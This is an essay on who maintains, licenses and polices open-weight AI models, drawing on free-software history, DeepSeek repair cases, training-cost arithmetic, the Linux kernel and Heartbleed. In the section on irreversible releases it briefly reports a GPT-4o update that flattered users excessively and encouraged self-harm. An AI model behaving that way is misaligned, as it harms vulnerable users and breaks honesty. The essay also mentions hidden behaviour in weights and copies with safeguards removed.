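# Who maintains and polices openly released AI model weights: what the free-software record predicts

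## What is an open-weight release, and in what sense is it a commons?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model outputs. Anyone with a copy can run, test and alter the model without going through the developer. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, says that important open-weight language models began with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. As of late 2026, companies in China, Europe and the United States publish weights for models that are months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service.

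Supporters often compare these releases to free software, such as the Linux operating system, whose users may run, study, change and share the code. The Free Software Foundation was founded in 1985, and paid and unpaid contributors have maintained the movement's programs ever since. If the comparison holds, people should come forward to maintain released weights too. How far it holds depends partly on what a developer releases.

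### What a release contains

A working model has an architecture (the plan of the calculation), a set of numbers called weights that fill in the plan, and a fairly short program that runs the two together. Training starts with more or less random weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of pieces of text, the weights settle into useful values.

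Large 4, a model from the Paris company Mistral, has one trillion weights. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that Mistral had put the finished weights on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a site that stores and distributes models).

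People who download such a model can run it on their own machines, paying only for hardware and electricity, or hire another company to host it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. Fine-tuning produces a derivative model, and so does compressing the weights to fit a smaller computer or merging two sets of weights.

Developers usually withhold the training data and the code used to prepare the data and train the model. They also tend to withhold intermediate snapshots of the weights and to describe the data only partly or not at all, according to the guide to open weights from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore lacks the means to repeat the training, which is one reason why weights are hard to repair.

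### Who publishes strong weights, and how far behind they are

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Mistral released those of Large 4 in the last week of October. Z.ai (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have also published weights, though several of them concentrate on stronger closed models.

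For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first date on which a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score on a common index and the date on which the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and Ergo was 175 days behind. Earlier figures show no obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The lag also keeps growing after release, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

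Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, put open-weight models' average lag behind closed ones at four months for the first part of 2026. The gap is wider in hacking and computer defence. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model Epoch had tested, matched the level closed models had reached at least six months earlier.

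The lag between open and closed models varies a good deal between tasks, which a single number of months does not show. In the tests that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, ahead of the 75.2 of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, which it keeps out of training data, Kimi scored 13.1 and Ergo 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable 5.2. Both comparisons deserve some caution because Amazon has an interest in how Ergo ranks among open models, is a large investor in Anthropic, and sells Claude models through its cloud. However, an independently run leaderboard also shows a wide gap on FrontierSWE v2, another public programming benchmark, where Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 and GLM-5.3 scored 30.2.

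### Open weights and open-source AI

People often call any model with downloadable weights "open source". The Open Source Initiative reserves the term for something more demanding. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which it issued in October 2024, an open-source AI system comes with four freedoms, taken over from free software:

- to use the system for any purpose without asking permission
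- to study how it works
- to modify it for any purpose
- to share it, changed or unchanged

In addition to permission, the Open Source Initiative requires what it calls the preferred form for making modifications, meaning the materials someone would choose to work from to change the system.

| Part of the system | Typical open-weight release | Open-source AI under version 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
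| Weights | Published, on terms the developer picks | Published, on terms the Initiative approves |
| Training code | Withheld | Published in full |
| Description of the training data | Partial or missing | Complete enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| The training data itself | Withheld | Sources listed where others can obtain the data; unshareable data may stay private |

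The last row is disputed. Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a definition which lets developers withhold some of the training data makes no sense, because for a neural network "the training data is the source code". The Initiative replies in its FAQ on the definition that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the data when they modify a trained model. It also wants open-source AI to exist in fields where the law forbids sharing the data, and Schneier concedes that it has a point there.

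Each side seems right about a different kind of change. Somebody can fine-tune a model's weights to make it write in a new style without looking at the original data, but tracing a false claim in its output to its source is hard without that data. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that a programmer can read source code but nobody can read a model in the same way, so people need information about the data to understand it.

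Few prominent models meet even the version of the definition that Schneier finds too weak. OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for open-source offices, listed Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the commercial models that do not meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of its data that the definition requires.

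Some models do come with data and code, mostly from research bodies. Lambert, who helped build Olmo at the research institute Ai2, names it along with Pythia, SmolLM and Marin. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added new facts to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise some and lose others. Nobody could run that experiment on Kimi or Ergo from the weights alone.

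### Upstream, pull request, fork and licence

Several terms from free software recur in arguments about weights, and an example can explain them. Suppose a firm writes a calendar program and publishes its source code, the human-readable text from which a computer builds the working program. The firm is the upstream developer, the one whose original version others build on. A user corrects the date of a public holiday in the code and sends the firm a pull request, a proposed change that the firm can accept, send back or refuse. If the firm later stops maintaining the program, users can copy the code and continue developing it under another name, creating a separate version called a fork.

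The licence determines what others may do with the code. Under a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, a phone maker may build the calendar into a closed product if it keeps the copyright notices. A copyleft licence, the best known being the GNU General Public License (GPL), also lets the phone maker use the calendar in its product, but requires it to give customers the source code of its version and the same freedoms it received. A use restriction forbids particular purposes or users. For example, the firm might bar employers from using the calendar to track their staff. The program would then not qualify as open source, because the Initiative's definition for software rules out discrimination against any field of activity.

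Developers of open weights use two of these three. Lambert lists DeepSeek under the MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Meta's Llama comes with an acceptable-use policy, which is a use restriction, and some other developers add conditions about revenue or branding.

Open-weight releases lack copyleft. "There is no GPL for weights," writes Stasenko, the founder of the French AI company Pleias, in *The Commons we have not (yet) created*. The Open Source AI Definition would permit one, since it allows a developer to require that modified versions carry the original terms, but no major developer wants it. A company can therefore take permissively licensed weights, improve them and keep the improvements to itself.

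### What copying leaves intact, and what runs short

Economists call a good rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others. Grass is rival because one cow can't eat what another has already eaten. Code and weights are not rival, since however many people download Ergo, the next person can get the same file.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) borrows an argument that Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom made about knowledge in 2007. They argued that copying information doesn't use it up, but storing it, checking it and keeping it fit for use take people and machines, which are limited. Without maintenance, a software library stops working as the programs around it change, and a benchmark loses its value once models have trained on its questions.

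Labour is one of the resources in short supply for open weights. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, 24% of 1,411 respondents named ongoing maintenance and updates as a challenge, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. Money to pay for such work is also short. Mozilla's figures show that open models account for about 20% of usage but 4% of revenue. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, repeats these figures and adds that maintainers of popular models may lack the means to sustain those models.

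Attention is even scarcer. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, but about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads, so most of the others presumably get little scrutiny.

Computing power matters much more for open-weight models than it did for software. It was the most common complaint in the same survey, at 27%, though that is mostly about the cost of running models rather than making them. Mistral's two months on 4,000 processors come to roughly 240,000 processor-days, or about 650 years on a single chip, which is more than any group of volunteers can supply.

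Trust is harder to measure. A downloader cannot check for unwelcome behavior by reading a trillion numbers, and has to rely on the publisher's reputation and on whatever tests others have run. The Initiative argues that users have grounds for mistrust when the publisher withholds the data without giving a reason.

### Ostrom's principles and the case against calling weights a commons

A commons, in the sense used by the people who study them, is a shared resource together with its users and the rules by which they look after it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that shared pastures end in ruin, because each herder gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied in 1990 that Hardin had described open access, a resource with no rules at all. Real fisheries, forests and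 irrigation systems often had rules, and some had lasted for centuries. The lasting ones tended to share eight features, which Garrido-Merchán restates for AI:

1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions and tie what people take to what they contribute.
3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect.
4. Monitors who answer to the users, or are the users.
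5. Penalties that start small and grow with the offence.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments that leave users free to organise themselves.
8. In large systems, several layers of organisation, with local groups nested inside wider ones.

Judged against that list, a set of published weights looks closer to Hardin's pasture than to Ostrom's fisheries, except that use doesn't deplete it. Anyone may download the weights, and nobody sees what downloaders do with them on private machines. Most licences require little in return, and the developer alone sets the terms and decides whether to release another version.

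Garrido-Merchán reaches much the same conclusion using a taxonomy. It crosses five layers of AI (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, energy) with eight functions, one for each of Ostrom's principles, and classifies institutions by the functions they perform at each layer. The resulting scale runs from closed services, through releases to approved parties only and then open weights, to models whose users also govern the data, computing power, documentation and energy behind them. The paper concludes that openness is necessary for a commons but not sufficient without the other conditions.

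Its clearest example near that far end is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an open scientific collaboration built on a public supercomputer in 2022. BLOOM would fail the Open Source Initiative's test because its licence restricts how the model may be used, which open source by definition does not allow. Ostrom's test does allow such restrictions, since a commons may limit what its members do with the resource, and BLOOM comes closer to meeting it than almost any other model.

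One can object that the taxonomy's test for a commons is too strict, since the people who write Linux have never governed the chip factories or power stations behind their computers, and hardly anyone denies that Linux is a commons. Stasenko's essay contains a fair answer. Free-software programmers already had the laptop, connection and time they needed, so whoever controlled the factories and power stations had little power over them. Training a large model requires a data centre, and its owner decides what gets built.

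Stasenko then calls corporate open weights a "revocable gift" and the community around them tenants. This overstates the danger to weights people have already downloaded, since a company that takes down its page cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. The description fits the next version much better, because the company can decline to publish it. Stasenko, whose company builds open training data, also has a stake in the argument that weights alone are not enough.

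The closest thing to a working commons may be the shared tools and standards around the weights, rather than the weights themselves. Garrido-Merchán finds contribution and layered organisation strongest in the shared software libraries, benchmarks and documentation standards that the whole field depends on. Much of this is ordinary open-source software or resembles it.

### Three jobs after release

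Once weights are public, three jobs need doing, though they may go undone. Maintenance means keeping a release usable, secure and up to date. Licence enforcement means finding breaches of the licence and getting them corrected. Misuse policing means finding and stopping harmful uses, whether or not they breach the licence.

The jobs need different people, and a model can need one without the others. A model needs maintenance if it starts to fail because the software that runs it has changed, even if no one has broken a rule or been harmed. A company that sells a fine-tuned model and strips out the copyright notice has breached a permissive licence, though its customers may be content. A fraudster who writes scam letters with DeepSeek's MIT-licensed weights and keeps every notice in place has not breached the licence.

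Use restrictions make the last two jobs overlap. The same fraud committed with Llama would also break Meta's acceptable-use policy, giving Meta a contractual complaint in addition to any police action. Anyone who wants to stop a fraudster using DeepSeek's weights has to look outside the licence, to the criminal law or to the companies whose servers the fraudster rents.

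## How do weights differ from source code as things to repair and build on?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model uses the weights and an ordinary program that loads them and does the arithmetic, and either can be faulty. Between September and November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek repaired one fault of each kind in closely related versions of the same model, so the repairs are easy to compare.

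### A fault in the code

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. Engineers at Baidu put it on their company's cloud platform on 8 October and found that it did much worse than its predecessor. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance* reports that the new model scored 47.8 on a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 59.2 for the old one. On a test of finding an item hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens (the word-sized pieces into which a model divides text), the new model succeeded 12.5% of the time and the old one 81.25%. The engineers tried two programs for running the model, and various settings, but the results did not improve.

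The cause was in the demonstration code that DeepSeek had published with the weights. One step of the calculation encodes each token's position in the text by operating on pairs of numbers. The main part of the model pairs each number with its neighbour, but a newly added part, which selects the earlier tokens that matter most, pairs numbers from the first half of the list with numbers from the second half. The demonstration code paired neighbours in both parts, so the new part often selected the wrong tokens.

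Once the engineers had found this, the repair was easy. DeepSeek added a switch to the relevant function and set it correctly where the new part called it, in about a dozen lines. DeepSeek's notice of 17 November names the module and the layout it needs. Baidu's engineers made the same change in their own system and sent a patch to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Other SGLang contributors were also working on the problem, including hlu1 (2025), who proposed a related change around the same day, pointed to an existing fix for the error and attached scores on mathematics tests. After the repair, Baidu measured 59.6 on the bug-fixing test and 100% on the long-text test.

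The fix required no change to the weights, so a company that had fine-tuned V3.2-Exp and ran the result with SGLang could get it by updating SGLang.

### A fault in the weights

An earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.1, sometimes put stray Chinese characters into its output. A user on the forum of the programming editor Cursor complained in a post, *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, that the character 极 often appeared in file paths and broke them. No line of code corresponded to this fault. Billions of weights contribute to each token, and the same weights help produce everything else the model writes.

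To address the problem, DeepSeek released a complete new set of weights, V3.1-Terminus, with the same architecture. DeepSeek (2025) announced the release on 22 September with the words "no more random chars", but on the model card, the documentation page that accompanies the weights, it claimed only to have reduced the problem.

The card compares the two versions on twelve tests. Nine scores rose, including one for very hard exam questions, from 15.9 to 21.7. Three fell. A competitive programming rating went from 2091 to 2046, a score for searching the Chinese web went from 49.2 to 45.0, and the third score barely moved. Some of these changes are probably noise. DeepSeek also worked on the model's coding and search abilities in the same update, so outsiders can't tell which changes came from fixing the stray characters. None of the tests counts those characters. DeepSeek also acknowledges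 in the card that some of the new weights are in the wrong number format, and defers the fix to "future model releases".

DeepSeek repaired the weights sooner, about a month after V3.1's release in August, whereas the code fault lasted seven weeks. Who could make the repair matters more than how long it took. Baidu's engineers could find the code fault and correct their own copy. Users of V3.1 could filter the character out of the output, or try to train it away and then check that nothing else had got worse, but most waited for DeepSeek.

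### Why fixes do not reach derivative models

A program usually lists the libraries it depends on by name and version. When a library's maintainers publish a fix, the program's developer can update to the new version, often with the help of a tool that suggests the change, and rerun the tests. Some developers neglect to do this.

A derivative model has no such link to its parent. It contains its own altered copy of the weights. Hugging Face displays the base model's name on the derivative's page, but that label doesn't carry any changes across. For example, Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V3.1-GGUF* is a compressed copy of the version with the stray characters, and people still downloaded it 8,785 times in a month in the summer of 2026, long after Terminus came out. Unsloth had made some corrections of its own, but to the chat template, the text pattern that marks where each speaker's turn begins, which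 anyone can change in a text editor. To pass on DeepSeek's repair, somebody has to compress Terminus from scratch and persuade people to switch.

The owner of a fine-tuned V3.1 has a harder task, which is to repeat the fine-tuning on Terminus and test the result. This is only possible if the owner kept the training examples and settings. A shortcut is to subtract V3.1's weights from those of Terminus and add the difference to the fine-tuned model, which is possible because all three models have the same structure. However, fine-tuning has already changed the weights that the correction was meant for, so the result may behave badly, and each owner has to test it.

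Long chains of modification make matters worse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries. The owner of a model three steps removed from V3.1 may never have heard of the fault. The weights will also have changed at each step, so anyone tracing the model's ancestry has to look for statistical similarities, whereas copied source code often contains whole matching lines.

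People who use a model through somebody else's servers depend on the operator to install repairs. DeepSeek switched its app, website and paid programming interface to Terminus at the same time, so their users got the repair without doing anything, but the Cursor user had to ask Cursor to switch. It is also hard for a model's developer to collect reports of faults. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that when many organisations each run their own copy of a model, the records of what users asked and how they rated the answers end up scattered among them.

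### The argument that weights allow neither pull requests nor forks

Outsiders help develop free software through two practices, pull requests and forks. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that open weights allow neither, using Meta's Llama as their main example.

Nobel and colleagues' example of a pull request comes from Intel and AMD, which regularly contribute code to Linux so that it works well on their chips. The companies do this for their own benefit, but other users gain too. Nobel and colleagues think outsiders can't do the same for a model. To propose an improvement with any confidence, a contributor would have to predict how the change would affect the model's behaviour, which would require understanding the training data and experimenting with it. They give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from Nigerian English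 in the training data, but outsiders can only guess at the cause.

A fork, in their account, needs complete control over the core of the project, including the ability to change the architecture and train again. Weights don't give that control because training is a lossy compression of the data, so one can't work out from the weights everything the model was trained on or how it was trained. Apple could build Darwin, the system underneath macOS, on earlier open-source projects because it had their source code. By contrast, the authors say, even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3. They add that anyone who makes a small change to a model has to make it again each time the developer releases a new version.

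The conclusion about pull requests fits what happens on model hubs. Hugging Face lets users propose changes to a model's files. On DeepSeek-V3.1's page, outsiders offered an edit to the readme file and a description of how the model calls tools, which change the documentation but not the weights. The same list also includes the request *Distill the model into 4 variants*.

Nobel and colleagues' reason is less convincing. Software maintainers also accept changes whose effects they can't fully predict, and rely on tests to catch problems. A model developer could likewise accept training examples, or even whole models, from outsiders and test the results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then training a single model to imitate them all. That method doesn't require one company to train every specialist. But a developer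 who accepted one from outside couldn't check it for hidden behaviour by reading its weights, and would have to pay for the training and testing needed to absorb it. Trust and money look like bigger obstacles than the missing data.

People can also repair a model without a diagnosis. If a model overuses "delve", someone can fine-tune it on text that doesn't, without knowing what caused the overuse. Programmers would consider this a bad way to fix bugs, but it is the normal method for weights.

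### What outsiders can change

Four techniques matter more than the argument about forks implies. Below, *W* stands for one of the many tables of numbers that make up a model's weights.

**Fine-tuning** can adjust every number in *W*, even in the largest open models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers this full-parameter training for the DeepSeek-V4 family on Huawei's Ascend hardware.

**Add-on weight files** leave *W* unchanged. In the most common version, called LoRA, the fine-tuner trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows deep, the add-on for that table holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. People can publish an add-on separately and users can remove it, much like a software patch. But it only fits models with tables of the same shape, and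 it may work poorly on weights other than those it was trained with. Choosing where to attach an add-on is more complicated in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the blocks of weights. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) is one of several recent works on the subject.

**Merging** combines models without any further training. Suppose that two groups fine-tune the same base *W*₀, one for law and the other for Swedish, and get *W*₁ and *W*₂. The simplest merged model is

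*W*₀ + (*W*₁ − *W*₀) + (*W*₂ − *W*₀)

and in practice people often scale the two differences down first. This resembles combining two programmers' changes to a shared program. The tools that programmers use for that will flag a conflict when both people have edited the same line. Merged weights come with no such warning, and a conflict only shows up as worse answers.

**Continued pretraining** means training a model further in the way it was first trained, on large amounts of general text. DeepSeek made the base model for V3.1 this way, by training the V3 weights on another 839 billion tokens.

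Continued training can change the architecture, which Nobel and colleagues call impossible with the weights alone. V3.2-Exp differs from V3.1-Terminus in its attention mechanism, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that DeepSeek added the new mechanism through continued training of the older model, and that the two score about the same on most tests. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes larger changes to a Korean model, whose developers raised the number of expert blocks from 128 to 320 and changed how attention works, but still started from selected weights of the previous version.

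Both developers were working on their own models and had their own data, so *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) is better evidence of what outsiders can do. It describes turning mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI into ordinary "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. The method cuts a model down and then trains the smaller version to imitate the original. The dense model made from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B has 3.3 billion weights, about as many as the original used for a single token. At least two of the three companies' models must have come from outside the group that did this work.

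Nobel and colleagues are right that no outsider could have built Llama 3 from Llama 2, but the secrecy of Llama 2's training data was probably a minor reason. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. An outsider with the whole Llama 2 data set would still have lacked most of the text that went into Llama 3, and the computers needed to train on it.

Withheld data matters more when someone wants to undo part of the original training. If a model has absorbed false or dangerous material, the surest remedy is to retrain it without that material, which requires the original data. Other remedies are weaker because, as Casper and colleagues report, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially alter afterwards. So an outsider can make a real fork of a model and take it in a new direction,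 but has much less control over what the fork inherits than someone who forks a program.

### Why adjusting is cheap and replacing is expensive

A widely used rule puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at about

6 × (weights active per token) × (training tokens).

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token in training. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The table applies the rule to that run, to a larger model from 2026, and to two ways of building on V3.

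| Training run | Active weights | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V3 to V3.1, continued pretraining (2025) | 37 billion | 839 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| V3, fine-tuning on a small data set | 37 billion | 10 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

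Fine-tuning V3 on ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, takes one part in 1.5 million of the computing used to pretrain it. For V4-Pro the figure is one part in 3.3 million, so the gap between the computing needed to adjust a model and to replace it widens as developers pretrain on more text.

DeepSeek put the cost of pretraining V3 at $5.3 million, assuming that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. At the same cost per token, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would cost less than $4. Nobody could actually do it for that, because the weights alone fill nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even at one byte per weight, and a fine-tuner also has to prepare examples, make several attempts and test the results. DeepSeek's own post-training of V3, which turned the raw model into a usable assistant, is a more realistic guide. It took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000. Post-training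 has probably become more expensive since then, given all the specialist models that DeepSeek trained for V4.

The cost of continued pretraining falls in between. The rule puts the step from V3 to V3.1 at about 6% of the original run, or $300,000, but it leaves out the extra work that long texts require. When DeepSeek first trained V3 on long texts, each token took about five times as many chip-hours as in ordinary pretraining. At that rate, the step to V3.1 would have cost up to $1.6 million. A medium-sized company could afford that, but a group of volunteers would struggle to.

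Fine-tuning is cheap because it starts from weights that someone has already paid to train. Those weights encode grammar, facts and programming ability, so a few thousand examples are often enough to change the tone of the output or improve the model at one kind of task. Anyone who downloads V3 gets the result of the $5.3 million for free, but replacing the model, perhaps to remove something it learned early in training, means spending that money again.

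DeepSeek's figure also leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so a newcomer would need more. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active weights from a South Korean government programme. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours on much newer hardware than DeepSeek used for V3. By contrast, a good desktop computer can rebuild a large program from its source code in minutes or hours.

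Tan and colleagues add that even running a large model is expensive. Most people can run a software library on the computer they already own, but large models need specialised chips for as long as anyone uses them. A volunteer who can't afford to run a model also can't test a fix for it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing weights, like publishing source code, is irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The company could have taken down its own page, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they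 had. The same is true of a published program with a security hole.

Old versions therefore stay in use after a better one appears. In September 2026, a year after Terminus came out, Hugging Face showed 229,363 downloads of the original V3.1 over the previous month. The figure for Terminus, from July 2026, was 12,670. The ratio is not very informative, because the months differ and automated systems inflate the counts by fetching the same files repeatedly. But many people were clearly still downloading the faulty version. Some may not know about the newer one, and others may have tested their products with V3.1 and see no reason to test again. Software users put off updates for the same reasons.

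This permanence protects users when a developer loses interest or changes the terms, but it equally protects people with bad intentions, who can keep whichever version suits them, including copies with the safeguards removed.

The differences bear on maintenance most of all, but they also complicate the other two jobs that arise after a release.

| | Source code | Weights | Job most affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
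| Finding a fault | Someone can trace it to particular lines | No line corresponds to it | Maintenance |
| Fixing it | Edit the lines and run tests | Train further and re-measure everything that matters | Maintenance |
| Passing on the fix | Dependent programs move to the new version | Owners must remake each derivative model | Maintenance, misuse policing |
| Starting again | Minutes or hours on a desktop computer | Months on hundreds or thousands of chips | Maintenance |
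| Recognising a copy | Matching lines of text | Statistical similarity between numbers | Licence enforcement |
| Taking out a harmful ability | Delete the code from the next version | Hard to remove once the model has learned it | Misuse policing |

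## Who has maintained free software, and who paid?

Baidu's engineers tracked down the fault in DeepSeek's demonstration code because Baidu was offering the model on its cloud platform. Much free software is maintained this way, as part of someone's paid job. Other programs, some just as widely used, have depended on one or two people working in their spare time.

### Who may change the code

Only a free-software project's maintainers can merge a proposed change into the official version. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, a new project starts with its founder as the only maintainer, and most projects stay that way. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares the first and latest versions of the governance documents of 637 projects. Over time the documents named more roles and described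 more duties. These projects are probably better organised than most, since many projects never write down any rules.

Large projects choose their leaders in different ways. Debian, an operating system assembled from thousands of free programs, began moving to annual elections in 1997. The developers of the Python programming language elect a board. Linus Torvalds still leads the project he founded, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system.

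Kernel developers email their changes to the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel, such as sound or networking. Other developers comment, and the author revises. A maintainer who accepts the change adds a "Signed-off-by" line and applies it to a separate copy of the kernel. Every nine or ten weeks Torvalds spends two weeks pulling in the maintainers' collected changes, then takes only fixes until the release. New maintainers are chosen without a vote. A maintainer who wants to leave or share the work usually picks a developer whose patches have been good for years, and Torvalds shows agreement by accepting that person's work.

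Foundations hold what an informal group can't easily own, such as a project's name, bank account and servers. They seldom decide what goes into the code. In *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects*, Dolan (2023) explains that the Linux Foundation requires its projects to transfer their trademarks to it, so that no one company controls the name. Contributors mostly keep their copyright. Thousands of people own parts of the kernel, so nobody could put it under stricter terms, as some companies have done with programs they controlled. Dolan is an executive at the Linux Foundation and, as one would expect, favors the arrangement. The kernel is a partial exception because Torvalds personally owns the Linux trademark, although the foundation pays his salary. European law now also gives such foundations some security duties.

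### Why companies pay for the Linux kernel

*Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counts 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in the Linux kernel released in February 2026, after a 70-day development cycle. Developers without an employer made 3.9% of the changes, and Corbet could not determine whether the developers behind another 9.8% had one. Company staff and consultants made the remaining 86%. The paid share could be as high as 96% if everyone in the unknown group has an employer, or somewhat below 86% if employees did some of the work in their own time. The count also gives a one-word correction the same weight as a large new feature.

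Corbet also counts the sign-offs that maintainers add to other people's changes, which are a better guide to who controls the kernel.

| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of maintainers' sign-offs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| None | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

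About 95% of the sign-offs came from people with a known employer, so volunteers are even rarer among the people who accept changes than among those who write them.

Chip makers such as Intel and AMD need Linux to run well on their products. If they kept their changes out of the official kernel, they would have to adapt them to a new version every ten weeks. Once the official kernel includes a change, other people help to keep it working. The kernel's copyleft licence doesn't require companies to get their changes accepted into the official kernel, so it doesn't fully explain why they contribute. A company that only runs Linux on its own servers doesn't even have to publish its changes. Meta, which runs a great many servers, presumably pays for kernel work because small gains in speed and reliability add up.

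Some companies sell the work itself. One is Bootlin, a French engineering firm, whose record of contributions also serves as advertising. It reports in *Linux 7.1 was released* that its staff contributed 116 changes to that version and reviewed or merged 137 patches by other people.

Reviewers aren't plentiful even in the Linux kernel, despite the money spent on it. Only 56% of the patches in version 6.19 had a reviewer's tag, and one developer, Charles Keepax, reviewed 310 of them, more than four a day. Newcomers also need reviewers' time, and many don't stay. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, 36% never contributed to another release and 32% contributed to at least four. Bootlin notes that the number of first-time contributors has risen a lot since version 7.0.

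### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed bug

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts internet connections, including those between browsers and websites. In 2014 it was at least as important to internet companies as the Linux kernel, but almost none of them paid for it.

At the end of 2011, OpenSSL's developers accepted a feature called the heartbeat. One computer sends another a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection still works. The new code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was 64,000 bytes long, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the keys that protected the site's traffic. A doctoral student had written the feature, and Stephen Henson, the only developer who reviewed it, missed the mistake.

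The bug shipped in a March 2012 release and went unfixed for two years. A researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon then found it independently, and the OpenSSL project announced it on 7 April 2014. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable.

Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, described them a few days later in the essay *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*. Donations typically came to about $2,000 a year. Consulting contracts brought in more, but only Henson worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought the project needed at least half a dozen full-time people. In the week after the announcement, the project received about $9,000 in donations, mostly in small sums from individuals.

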